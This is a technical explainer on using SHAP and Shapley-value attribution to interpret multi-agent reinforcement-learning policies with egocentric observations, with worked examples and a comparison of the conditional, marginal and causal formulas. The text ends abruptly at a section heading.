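# SHAP feature attribution for multi-agent continuous-control policies with partial, egocentric observations

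## Background: what the policy sees, what it does, and how SHAP divides its output

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides a machine-learning model's output among its inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed it for prediction models in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. In a bank's credit model, for example, SHAP gives an applicant's income, age and existing debt a positive or negative number each, and the numbers add up to the gap between that applicant's score and the average score. Researchers have since applied SHAP to control policies. A policy is a function, usually a neural network, that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes. For a policy, the output that SHAP divides is an action, such as how sharply a simulated fish, a car or a drone turns.

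*Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (Mi, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies SHAP to the policy of simulated prey that flee from predators. Each prey is one of many, perceives only its nearest neighbours, and acts by outputting a turning rate and an acceleration, both real numbers. These traits all affect what a SHAP value means.

### Many agents, each with a partial view

These policies are trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. In the simplest setting, a single agent observes the complete state of the world. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes two departures from this setting: partial observability, in which the agent receives only part of the information about the state, and multi-agent learning, in which several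 agents share an environment and each must take the others' behaviour into account.

A partially observable stochastic game combines the two. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) describes it as a game in which, at each time step, the world is in some state, each agent receives its own observation, and all agents act simultaneously. The joint action and chance determine the next state, and each agent receives its own reward. *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025) adds two conditions that suit swarms and vehicles: actions are continuous rather than discrete, and after training the agents act on their own observations alone, without exchanging messages.

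Most decentralized methods give this independence a precise form. Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Graph Policies*, write it as a product with one factor per agent:

$$\pi(a_1,\dots,a_N \mid o_1,\dots,o_N) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)$$

Here $o_i$ is agent *i*'s observation and $a_i$ is its action. To explain one prey's action, an analyst needs only that prey's observation and the policy. However, SHAP values for single actions do not directly explain the shape of a flock, because no single run of the network outputs that shape.

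Under parameter sharing, several agents use one policy network, and each feeds in its own observation. *Predator-prey survival pressure is sufficient to evolve swarming behaviors* (Li, Li and Zhao, 2023), whose setting Mi and colleagues later adopted, gives all prey one network and all predators another. Prey in different places still act differently because their observations differ. A shared policy can also control a different number of agents than it was trained with. Li and colleagues trained with 10 prey and 3 predators, then ran the same policy on 50 prey.

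*Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also describes a single network for all vehicles, which is possible because the vehicles follow the same equations of motion. In *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies* (2026), the shared network's input also contains a one-hot index, a row of zeros with a single 1 that marks which vehicle the observation belongs to. The index lets two vehicles act differently in the same situation, but it also makes identity an input feature, so SHAP will assign it a share of the action. Without an index, every agent's SHAP values describe the same function, so an analyst can pool observations from the whole group.

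### The egocentric observation vector

An egocentric observation describes the world relative to the agent. In Li and colleagues' simulation, a prey perceives at most six prey and six predators at once, all within a disk around itself. They took the limit of six from research on birds, which interact with six neighbours on average. The observation vector holds the prey's own position, velocity and heading, followed by slots that each hold one neighbour's relative position and heading. Mi and colleagues order the slots by distance, nearest first.

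The vector includes only the six nearest agents of each kind within range, and zeros fill any empty slots. Its length is therefore fixed, which keeps the network simple. If a heading counts as one angle, the vector has 41 numbers, with 5 for the prey itself and 3 for each of twelve neighbours.

Slots are ranked by distance, so the nearest predator at one time step may be the second nearest at the next. A SHAP value for the nearest predator's position therefore applies to whichever predator is nearest at that time step. A relative position of (0, 0) marks an empty slot, but taken literally it places a neighbour exactly on top of the agent. Unlike the egocentric features, the prey's own position is a location in the arena, which is useful information where the arena has walls.

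### Which number SHAP divides

The prey's network outputs two numbers, an acceleration $a_F$ along the heading and a turning rate $a_R$. Li and colleagues trained a deterministic policy, so the same observation always yields the same pair. During training, they added random noise to the network's output to make the prey try new actions. For a deterministic policy, SHAP explains the action the network outputs, without this noise.

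Other algorithms train stochastic policies, which output a probability distribution over actions. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the usual Gaussian form, in which the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation and the agent draws its action from that distribution. When a policy chooses from a short list of actions, SHAP can divide the probability of the chosen action among the features. Any exact value of a continuous action generally has probability zero, so *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) divides the mean action instead.

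The derivation assumes a fixed standard deviation. If the network also outputs the standard deviation, SHAP values for the mean do not show which features make the agent's behaviour more or less variable. The standard deviation would need a separate attribution.

SHAP values have the same unit as the action. The driving network in *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies* ends in a function that limits its output to between −1 and 1. Multiplying that output by 9.81 m/s² gives an acceleration, so the SHAP values for that network are accelerations too.

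An action is also different from its consequences. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a car at a junction where both roads to the destination are the same length. The road sign determines which way the car turns but doesn't affect the length of the trip. SHAP values for the policy's output attribute the turn to the sign. Attributing the trip's outcome to features requires a separate calculation with the reward as the payoff.

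Some multi-agent work computes Shapley values with agents, rather than features, as the players. *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, by Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues, cites a study by Heuillet and colleagues that uses such values to measure each agent's contribution to a team's reward. These values rank the agents but do not explain their actions.

### The Shapley value and its axioms

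SHAP is based on a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. Beechey and colleagues illustrate the rule with a parliament of 100 seats, where parties A and B hold 49 seats each, party C holds 2, and a motion needs a simple majority. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, the second to join always turns it from a losing coalition into a winning one. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. C therefore has as much power as A or B, despite holding only 2 seats.

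In general, let $F$ be a set of $n$ players, and let the characteristic function $v$ give the payoff $v(C)$ of every coalition $C$. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the player's marginal contribution to one coalition. The fraction is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the members of $C$ come before $i$. The Shapley value is thus the player's average marginal contribution over all orders, and it is the only division that satisfies four axioms:

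- **Efficiency:** the values add up to $v(F) - v(\emptyset)$, the payoff of the full group minus the payoff of the empty one.
- **Linearity:** if a new game is a weighted sum of two games, each player's value in it is the same weighted sum of that player's values in the two games.
- **Symmetry:** two players who make equal marginal contributions to every coalition receive equal values.
- **Nullity:** a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives zero.

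Nullity rules out splitting the payoff equally among all players, which satisfies the other three axioms but rewards a player who adds nothing. Lundberg and Lee derived the same formula from a different set of properties. One of these properties, consistency, requires that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution increases or stays the same regardless of the other inputs, the value assigned to that feature must not decrease.

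SHAP explains a policy by treating the input features as the players and one output of the policy, such as the turning rate, as the payoff. Then $v(F)$ is the action the agent takes given its whole observation. A network built for 41 inputs cannot run on five, so for smaller coalitions the characteristic function $v$ has to supply something in place of the hidden features. The axioms determine how to divide the payoff for a given $v$, but they do not determine $v$ itself. Lundberg and Lee defined it as the expected output given the known features, but their algorithm fills in the hidden features without regard to the known ones, as Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) point out in *shapr*.

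### KernelSHAP step by step

The formula sums over every coalition of features, and $n$ features form $2^n$ coalitions. A prey's observation has 41 numbers, which form about 2.2 trillion coalitions. Each coalition also needs an average over possible states, so the amount of exact computation scales with the number of coalitions times the number of states, as Beechey and Şimşek (2025) note in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*.

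Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP algorithm makes do with a sample. It relies on the fact that the Shapley values also solve a weighted linear regression. For one explained observation $x$ the procedure is:

1. **Sample coalitions.** Write each coalition as a string $z$ with one digit per feature, 1 for known and 0 for hidden. Draw the strings at random, with probabilities proportional to the kernel weights below.
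2. **Fill in the hidden features.** Known features keep their values from $x$. Hidden features take theirs from the background set, a collection of stored observations. Run the policy on the filled-in observations and average the outputs. The average is the estimate of $v(C)$.
3. **Fit a linear model.** Choose the coefficients of $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_j \phi_j z_j$ that minimise the weighted squared differences between $g(z)$ and the averages from step 2.
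4. **Read off the coefficients.** Each $\phi_j$ is the SHAP value of feature $j$, and $\phi_0$ is the baseline, the policy's average output over the background set.

The result is an addition that anyone can check: the agent's action equals its average action plus the SHAP values of all features.

The kernel weight of a coalition with $|C|$ known features is

$$k(n,|C|) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|C|}\,|C|\,(n-|C|)}$$

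The kernel gives the most weight to very small and very large coalitions. With 41 features, a coalition of one has a weight of 1/41, and a coalition of twenty has a weight of about 3.5 × 10⁻¹³. This makes sense because revealing a single feature shows its effect alone, and hiding a single feature shows what it adds to the rest. The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so KernelSHAP always includes both, which forces the fitted model to match the baseline and the actual action. When KernelSHAP samples the remaining coalitions according to the kernel, the regression weights each one by how often it was drawn, to avoid applying the kernel twice.

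Drawing each coalition together with its complement, in which known and hidden features are swapped, improves the estimates and takes little extra computation. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that this pairing improves the estimates. In experiments by Jullum and colleagues, pairing combined with a correction to the regression weights matched the accuracy of standard KernelSHAP with 5% to 50% of the coalitions.

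According to the SHAP library's documentation, KernelSHAP by default uses $2n + 2048$ samples per explained observation, or 2,130 for a prey's 41 numbers. With 100 background observations to fill in for each sampled coalition, one explanation takes 213,000 runs of the policy network. Since version 0.47.0, KernelSHAP also selects ten features by default and leaves the others at zero. At least 31 of the prey's 41 values would then be zero because of this setting, so a zero would not be evidence that the policy ignores the feature. An analyst who wants all 41 values has to change the default.

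A policy with several outputs has a separate set of SHAP values for each action dimension. The prey's 41 features and two actions give 82 values per observation. One run of the network produces both outputs, so the second set takes little extra computation. The two sets are not directly comparable because a turning rate and an acceleration have different units. Engelhardt and colleagues divide each set by the standard deviation of the corresponding action before they combine them.

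### A prey with two features

To illustrate the arithmetic with a toy policy, suppose a prey observes only two things about a predator. The feature *b* is +1 if the predator is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. The feature *n* is 1 if the predator is near and 0 if it is far. The prey's turning rate is *a* = −*b* × *n*, where a negative number means a turn to the right. The prey turns away from a near predator and goes straight when the predator is far.

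Let all four combinations of *b* and *n* be equally common in the background set, and take the observation *b* = 1, *n* = 1: a predator on the left and near. The prey turns right, with *a* = −1. For each coalition, KernelSHAP fills in whatever is hidden and averages the actions:

| Known features | Filled-in observations (*b*, *n*) | Actions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 1), (1, 0), (−1, 1), (−1, 0) | −1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
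| *b* | (1, 1), (1, 0) | −1, 0 | −0.5 |
| *n* | (1, 1), (−1, 1) | −1, 1 | 0 |
| *b* and *n* | (1, 1) | −1 | −1 |

There are two joining orders. If *b* comes first, it moves the average from 0 to −0.5, and *n* then moves it to −1. If *n* comes first, it changes nothing, and *b* then moves the average from 0 to −1. The mean change over both orders is (−0.5 − 1)/2 = −0.75 for *b* and (−0.5 + 0)/2 = −0.25 for *n*. The two values add up to −1, the action (−1) minus the baseline (0).

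The regression gives the same answer. With two features, both one-feature coalitions have weight 1/2. The empty coalition fixes $\phi_0$ at 0, and the full one requires $\phi_b + \phi_n = -1$. Minimising ½($\phi_b$ + 0.5)² + ½$\phi_n$² under that condition gives $\phi_b$ = −0.75 and $\phi_n$ = −0.25.

*n* receives a share even though knowing it alone leaves the average at 0. The side alone accounts for −0.5. The other −0.5 arises only when the predator is both on the left and near, and the Shapley value splits this joint effect equally, giving −0.25 to each feature. In this policy, nearness determines whether the agent turns but never the direction. Its SHAP value is negative here because the turn is to the right.

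SHAP values can be nonzero even when the action equals the baseline. For a far predator on the left (*b* = 1, *n* = 0), the action and the baseline are both 0, but the SHAP values are −0.25 for *b* and +0.25 for *n*. Knowing that the predator is on the left lowers the expected turning rate, and learning that it is far brings it back to 0.

When the predator is on the right, the SHAP values have the same magnitudes but opposite signs. Each feature's signed values therefore average to zero over the four observations, so analysts usually rank features by mean absolute value, which is 0.5 for *b* and 0.25 for *n*. A different mix of near and far predators in the background set would change these numbers. The two features vary independently in this set, so filling in the missing feature gives the same result whether or not it takes account of the known one.

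### Why logged behaviour is not a set of independent draws

Data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when every data point comes from the same probability distribution and no point carries information about another. This is usually a safe assumption when SHAP is applied to prediction models, for instance when each row is a different loan applicant. An agent's logged observations are not independent, because each depends on the agent's previous observation and action, so consecutive entries are nearly identical. Prey recorded at the same moment also appear in one another's observations. Nor are the observations identically distributed, because their mix shifts during an episode, from scattered prey at the start to tight flocks later. Throughout the episode, the mix also depends on the policy that the analyst is trying to explain.

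## What theory says about hiding part of an observation

A policy network cannot run on part of its input, so every SHAP value depends on an assumption about what the agent would do if part of its observation were hidden.

The road-sign example of Beechey and colleagues shows how this assumption changes Shapley values. At each junction, a car reads a sign showing an arrow and the distance to its destination. At the first junction, the arrow points right, the distance is 10 miles, and the car turns right. If the car would turn at random without seeing the arrow, the arrow's Shapley value for the probability of turning right is 0.5, and the distance's value is 0. If the car would instead turn right on seeing only "10 miles", each feature has a value of 0.25, even though the car behaves the same way in both cases when it sees the whole sign.

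An analyst could try to observe the missing behaviour by training a new policy for each coalition, but for a prey that would mean trillions of policies. Beechey and colleagues raise the deeper objection that the new policy solves a different learning problem, so it may not behave as the original agent would, especially if the original was not optimal. Another option is to feed the network a placeholder value for each hidden feature, but a network trained without the placeholder won't necessarily treat it as missing information. Zeros would be a particularly poor choice for the prey, because a slot of zeros already means that no neighbour is there.

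The Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning (SVERL) framework leaves the policy unchanged. When part of an observation is hidden, it averages the policy's output over situations that the agent encounters.

### The conditional formula

For continuous actions, Beechey and colleagues define a continuous policy game. In a state $s$, the payoff of a coalition $C$ is the action to expect from the agent if it knew only the features in $C$. With $\mu(s)$ for the policy's mean action, the payoff is

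$$v_s(C) = \mathbb{E}[\mu(S) \mid S_C = s_C] = \sum_{s' \in \mathcal{S}^+} p^{\pi}(s' \mid s_C)\,\mu(s')$$

Here $s_C$ stands for the known values and $\mathcal{S}^+$ for all states in which the episode has not ended. The steady-state distribution $p^{\pi}$ gives how often each state occurs while the agent follows its policy $\pi$. The payoff is the average action over all visited states that share the known values with $s$, weighted by $p^{\pi}$. If all features are known, only $s$ itself remains and the payoff is $\mu(s)$. If none are known, the same weighted average covers all visited states and gives the baseline.

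Beechey, Smith and Şimşek had already given this formula for deterministic policies in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023). They warned against using it on discrete actions, because the average of "left" and "brake" is meaningless. This particular problem does not arise with turning rates, because averaging two of them gives another turning rate.

The case for this particular average is a least-squares result. Write $\omega(S_C)$ for the conditional average, and let $g$ be any other function that sees only the known features and tries to reproduce the policy's action. The mean squared error of $g$ splits into two parts:

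$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\mu(S)-g(S_C))^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\mu(S)-\omega(S_C))^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\omega(S_C)-g(S_C))^2\bigr]$$

The first part is the variation in the action that the known features cannot explain, and it does not depend on $g$. The second part is zero when $g$ equals $\omega$. The conditional average $\omega$ therefore deviates least from the full policy among all policies that use only the known features.

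This result depends on the measure of error and on the states over which the error is averaged. Suppose a prey meets a predator head-on and swerves hard left or hard right, equally often, depending on a hidden feature. The conditional average minimises the squared error, but it is a strange description of the prey's behaviour because it has the prey swimming straight at the predator, which it never does. The choice of states matters even more. If the error is averaged over artificial states in which the known and hidden features vary independently, the same proof shows that the marginal formula minimises the error instead. The theorem therefore cannot be used to choose between the formulas, because it assumes that only visited states count.

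### The marginal formula and the case for each side

The marginal formula keeps the known values and takes the hidden ones from any visited state, whether or not that state resembles the one under explanation:

$$v_s(C) = \sum_{s' \in \mathcal{S}^+} p^{\pi}(s')\,\mu(s_C, s'_{\bar{C}})$$

$\bar{C}$ stands for the hidden features. KernelSHAP estimates this quantity using the background set in place of the steady-state distribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the marginal and conditional formulas agree only when the features are mutually independent, as they were for the toy prey with two features.

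The marginal and conditional formulas can give different attributions even for the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which ignores $x_2$. If both features are standard normal with correlation 0.8, then at the point where both equal 1, the marginal formula assigns 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. Under the conditional formula, learning only that $x_2$ is 1 raises the expected value of $x_1$ from 0 to 0.8. The feature $x_2$ therefore contributes 0.8 if it is added first and nothing if it is added second, which averages to 0.4, and $x_1$ receives the remaining 0.6.

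Defenders of the marginal formula regard that 0.4 as an error, since changing $x_2$ never changes the output. Chen, Janizek and colleagues produced the same effect in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), using health records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model that used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. Body mass index was not an input, but the conditional formula still gave it credit because it correlates with the inputs.

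When features depend on one another, the marginal formula can mix values from two states into one that cannot exist, and the policy network was not trained to give a meaningful output there. Beechey and colleagues therefore prefer the conditional formula. They also doubt that guaranteeing zero attribution to unused features is very useful, because neural networks tend to use every input at least a little.

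The road-sign example illustrates both points. The car meets only two signs. The first points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the second points left and gives 2 miles. Each sign makes up half of the car's steady-state distribution. The table shows the probability of turning right at the first sign. It includes the conditional result from Beechey and colleagues and adds marginal results for two cars, one that follows only the arrow and one that uses only the distance.

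| Formula | Car | Nothing known | Arrow known | Distance known | Both known | Arrow's value | Distance's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | either | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Marginal | follows the arrow | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Marginal | goes by distance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The two cars behave identically on the road. The conditional formula depends only on what the policy does in visited states, so it gives both cars the same values. The marginal formula gives them different values, but only because it tests them on signs they never encounter, such as an arrow to the right with a distance of 2 miles. The marginal values would be the better guide to what each car does next if someone repainted a sign, while the conditional values show which parts of the sign carry the information associated with a right turn.

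Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values should depend on the purpose, and each did better in one of their two tests. In the first, they ranked the features of loan applicants by Shapley value and set the top features to their averages, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the marginal ranking, because the conditional ranking placed some features that the model barely used near the top. In the second, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking found more of those 40 genes, because it also gave credit to correlated genes that the fitted model had dropped.

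Studies of animal-like swarms often have both purposes. Suppose a tight group of prey swims in one direction, so one animal's six neighbours all have the same heading, and the network uses only the nearest neighbour's heading. The conditional formula gives each neighbour a sixth of the credit, and the marginal formula gives all of it to the nearest. The conditional values would badly mislead an analyst who wants to know how many neighbours the network responds to. But the marginal values depend on neighbour arrangements that may never occur.

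A paper's software does not always compute the formula in its text. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) adopt the conditional formula for policies that play video games, arguing that simple masking produces unrealistic states. But their algorithm calls SHAP on each recorded state and has no step that estimates the conditional distribution.

The toy prey's signed SHAP values averaged to zero, and this holds more generally. Beechey and colleagues prove this for conditional SHAP values that explain behaviour, averaged over the steady-state distribution. Marginal values also average to zero if the explained observations and the background set come from the same distribution, because swapping a coalition's known and hidden features then leaves the average output unchanged. A signed average clearly different from zero is a sign that the two sets come from different distributions.

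### The causal formula and the robot arm

The marginal formula cuts every link between features, while the conditional formula follows every correlation, whichever way the causation runs. Heskes and colleagues proposed a causal formula that follows links only from cause to effect:

$$v_s(C) = \mathbb{E}[\mu(S) \mid do(S_C = s_C)]$$

The *do* symbol comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causation and means that the features in $C$ are set from outside, which changes their effects but not their causes. For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ again, with a correlation of 0.8, the attribution to $x_2$ depends on which feature causes the other. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, setting $x_2$ doesn't change $x_1$, so $x_2$ receives 0. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, setting $x_2$ changes $x_1$, so $x_2$ receives 0.4.

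The vocabulary is confusing because Chen and colleagues call the marginal formula "interventional" and write it with the same symbol as the causal formula. They mean an intervention on the network's input vector, where changing one number leaves the others unchanged. In the causal formula, the intervention happens in the world, so other features can change as a result.

Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021), in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, compared KernelSHAP with causal SHAP on a robot arm that moves a lever to a target angle. Its policy is a deterministic network with eight inputs:

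- three joint angles
- the opening of the gripper
- the horizontal and vertical distances from the end of the arm to the lever
- the lever's current angle and its target angle

The network has four outputs. Three move the shoulder, elbow and wrist joints, and the sign of the fourth determines whether the gripper opens or closes. After training the policy in simulation, Remman and colleagues ran the real arm for 15 test episodes. They chose moments to explain and took the background set from the episodes that contained none of those moments.

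Causal SHAP also needs a causal ordering of the inputs. Remman and colleagues put the target angle first, then the joint angles, then the gripper opening and the two distances, and the lever's current angle last. They analysed three moments in detail, when the arm pushed, grasped and pulled the lever.

Causal SHAP generally gave the joint angles more credit than KernelSHAP did, and the distances to the lever less. The difference was largest during the pull, when the two distances made up more than half of the total magnitude of KernelSHAP's values for three of the four actions. Both results make sense because the joint angles determine where the end of the arm is, so the two groups of inputs carry much of the same information. KernelSHAP credits the distances because the network uses them directly, while causal SHAP passes part of that credit back to the joints that produce them.

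Remman and colleagues find the causal values closer to human intuition, since three of the actions move the joints. But intuition is a weak test, and the causal values aren't always closer to it. At the moment of the grasp, the lever's current angle had the lowest values overall under causal SHAP and the highest under KernelSHAP. Remman and colleagues call this curious, because grasping the lever requires knowing where it is. They suspect that causal SHAP moved credit to inputs earlier in the ordering.

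The ordering also required some false causal assumptions. The target angle has no causal link to the other inputs but still needed a place in the list. The joint angles had to count as causes of the gripper opening, because the software could not represent two groups that both affect a third without affecting each other.

Frye and colleagues proposed a different use of causal knowledge, which gives weight only to joining orders that respect the causal order (as explained by Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025, in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, then $x_1$ always joins first and receives all the credit for $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$.

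Little in a flock can be put in such an order, because the prey react to one another and so each position in an observation is both a cause and an effect of the others. An analyst could treat the neighbours as a single group of mutually interacting features, but within that group causal SHAP then gives the same result as the conditional formula.

### Why an action and its return need separate attributions

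All the formulas so far divide an action. Beechey and colleagues call this explaining behaviour and distinguish it from explaining outcomes and predictions. The outcome they study is the expected return, the total reward the agent can expect to collect from a state onwards. A prediction is an estimate of that return, such as the output of a value network.

To explain an outcome, they ask what return the agent would get from state $s$ if it acted using only the known features whenever it was in $s$ and using full information everywhere else. To explain a prediction, they leave the agent's behaviour unchanged and ask what return an observer would expect after seeing only the known features.

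The road signs separate all three. Each move costs the car 1 point, and reaching the destination earns 10. At the first junction both roads are equally long, so the return is 8 either way and the sign's outcome values are zero. At the second junction the correct turn gives a return of 9, while the wrong one takes the car off the map and gives −1. A random turn there is therefore worth 4 on average. In this example the arrow and the distance always receive equal values, so the table shows one number for each feature:

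| Sign | Behaviour: probability of the turn taken | Outcome: return | Prediction: estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 10 miles | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Left, 2 miles | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

The first sign's prediction values are negative because it shows that the car is still far away, where the expected return is 8, below the average of 8.5. At the second junction, a car without the sign would lose 5 points on average, and the two features share those 5 points.

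SHAP values that explain an agent's predictions are easy to mistake for ones that explain its outcomes. Several earlier studies explained predictions, because they applied SHAP to a value network. Against a perfect Tic-Tac-Toe opponent, an agent that plays well always draws, so its value estimate is zero in every position. Every square therefore gets a SHAP value of zero for the prediction, even when the agent must immediately block a winning move. The SHAP values for the outcome are highest for the opponent's two marks that make the block necessary.

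Conversely, a feature can receive a nonzero value even when the agent doesn't need it. In a small grid where the best move is always north, Beechey and colleagues found a prediction value of −0.5 for the agent's vertical coordinate in one of the starting squares, although hiding that coordinate would change neither the agent's move nor its return.

SHAP values for a fleeing prey's turning rate describe how the prey behaves. They don't show whether the turn helps it survive, which an analyst has to measure by experiment.

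### Observations instead of states, and the influence of other agents

Beechey and colleagues developed SVERL for a single agent that sees the full state. Partial observability changes little in the mathematics for explaining behaviour. The observation $O$ replaces the state $S$, and the payoff becomes $\mathbb{E}[\mu(O) \mid O_C = o_C]$, averaged over the observations the agent receives. The least-squares proof still works because it does not rely on $S$ describing the whole world.

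Partial observation changes what SHAP values mean. A predator outside the prey's observation range cannot receive a SHAP value, even if it is the reason the prey's neighbours are turning. The neighbours' headings receive the credit instead, which correctly describes the network's computation but omits the predator's role in the event. If the policy has memory, its action also depends on earlier observations, so the analyst has to treat the memory as another player or hold it fixed.

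Outcomes are harder to carry over to partial observations because many states can produce the same observation and lead to different returns, so the return must be averaged over those states. Hiding a feature "in state $s$" also becomes hiding it whenever the agent receives observation $o$. If several agents share one network, the analyst must decide whether to hide the feature from one agent or all of them. The returns can differ because a flock may be able to compensate for one impaired member but not for a hundred.

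The steady-state distribution describes how often a prey meets each situation. These frequencies depend on the policies of the predators and the other prey as well as its own, because the next state depends on the joint action. Both formulas use these frequencies, so if the predators change their tactics, the SHAP values of an unchanged prey network can change, even for the same observation and action.

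The toy prey from the previous section, which has a turning rate of −*b* × *n*, is an example. A predator is again near and on the left. Suppose the predators learn to approach only from the left, so that half of the time a predator is near and on the left, and the other half it is far and on the right.

| Predators' tactics | Formula | Baseline | Value of *b* (side) | Value of *n* (nearness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
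| All combinations equally common | both | 0 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| Near only on the left | conditional | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Near only on the left | marginal | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The baseline moves because the prey now turns right half the time. Under the conditional formula, the two features become interchangeable, since either one reveals the other. Under the marginal formula, the attribution to nearness drops to 0, although the prey would not have turned without it. This is because the contributions of nearness cancel out, 0.5 when it joins first and −0.5 when it joins second. The first contribution relies on a near predator on the right, which no longer occurs.

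SHAP values from a multi-agent system describe a policy acting among particular other agents. Two studies of the same network can both be right and still report different values if they recorded it against different opponents. While the other agents are still learning, the frequencies of observations keep changing, and the values have to be recomputed.

### FastSVERL and the problem of continuous states

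Beechey and colleagues give no worked example of the continuous policy game, because it would require estimating the steady-state distribution and conditional averages in a continuous space. For discrete actions, Beechey and Şimşek developed FastSVERL, which trains networks to estimate these quantities.

The first network learns the characteristic function. During training, it receives a visited state with a random subset of features replaced by a special value that never occurs naturally, and it predicts the policy's output for the complete state. Many states look the same after masking, so the network minimises its squared error by predicting the policy's average output over those states, which is exactly the conditional payoff. Unlike the policy, this network has learned to treat the special value as a missing feature.

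A second network learns to output the Shapley values of all features in a single run. Its training minimises the same kind of weighted squared error as KernelSHAP's regression, but over many states at once. A final correction spreads any remaining error evenly over the features, so that the values add up as the efficiency axiom requires.

Beechey and Şimşek checked the accuracy in small games where they could compute the exact values. Their main test was a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for both the characteristic functions and the Shapley values of the outcome, so the typical error was less than 0.1. Errors in the first network carried over to the second.

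They also trained FastSVERL on versions with up to 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Training settled after roughly a million updates, but no exact values exist for comparison, so a low training error shows only that the second network agrees with the first. In a separate test on grids of different sizes, the amount of training needed grew with the number of states and hardly at all with the number of features. This is encouraging for a prey with 41 inputs, but less so when those inputs are real numbers, which allow far more states.

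FastSVERL needs states from the policy under explanation. When new recordings are too expensive, Beechey and Şimşek reuse old ones from training, when the agent still followed earlier policies. They weight each recorded state by the ratio

$$\frac{\pi(s_t, a_t)}{\pi_t(s_t, a_t)}$$

The numerator is the probability of the recorded action under the final policy, and the denominator is its probability under the policy the agent followed at the time. Actions typical of the final policy therefore count for more. The ratio is a stand-in for the change in how often the state occurs, which is the quantity needed but is unknown.

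In the small Mastermind game, this weighting reduced the error, but not as much as fresh data from the final policy did. In a seven-state grid, the raw weights made the estimates worse than no weighting, and they helped only after Beechey and Şimşek rescaled them within each batch.

This correction is hard to apply to swarms. A deterministic policy with continuous actions, such as the prey's, has no probability density to put in the numerator. In old recordings, every other agent was also following an older policy, so a ratio for one agent's action corrects only part of the mismatch.

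Beechey and Şimşek expect their methods to extend to partial observability and continuous actions. They see continuous state spaces as the main difficulty, because stored experience covers the steady-state distribution only thinly there. For example, one of their shortcuts skips the first network and instead draws a stored state whose known values exactly match those of the state being explained. This halved the total training time in Mastermind, but in a continuous space a neighbour's relative position almost never repeats exactly, so there would usually be no stored state to draw. They suggest learning a model of the distribution, which could fill the gaps between recorded states. For a flock, such a model would have to capture how all the agents move together.

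## How egocentric, multi-agent data affect the choice of background observations

KernelSHAP requires a background set but not a model of how the flock moves. Good background observations are harder to find for a flock than for a table of loan applicants.

### Three kinds of dependence in the logs

In a flock's logs, observations are dependent across successive time steps and between prey that swim together, and the features within a single observation also depend on each other.

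Observations are correlated over time and across agents, so a background set is less informative than its size suggests. Mi and colleagues logged 50 prey over 500 time steps, giving 25,000 observations, and used 100 random ones as the background set. If a flock takes 50 steps to get into a noticeably different situation, 500 steps contain only about ten situations, however many observations the analyst draws from them.

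Adding more prey from the same moment helps less than one might expect. If the turning rates of any two prey at one moment have a correlation of 0.5 and a variance of $\sigma^2$, the variance of the average over 50 prey is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{50}\,(1 + 49 \times 0.5) \approx 0.51\,\sigma^2$$

An average over two independent prey would be about as precise. Engelhardt and colleagues therefore treat the size of a background set as only an upper bound on the number of independent samples in it.

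This also limits what a confidence interval can show. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, compute a SHAP value for each of $N$ background observations and give the average a 95% interval of ±1.96 times their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{N}$. If the analyst draws the background set at random from a log, the interval shows how far the result may be from the one for the complete log, but not whether the log is typical of the policy. The second problem is the bigger worry if the log holds only ten situations. Analysts can reduce it by recording many episodes and taking one prey's observation from each of a set of moments far apart in time.

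None of this helps with dependence between the features of one observation. A larger background set only adds more combinations of known values from one observation with hidden values from another.

### Neighbour arrangements that cannot occur

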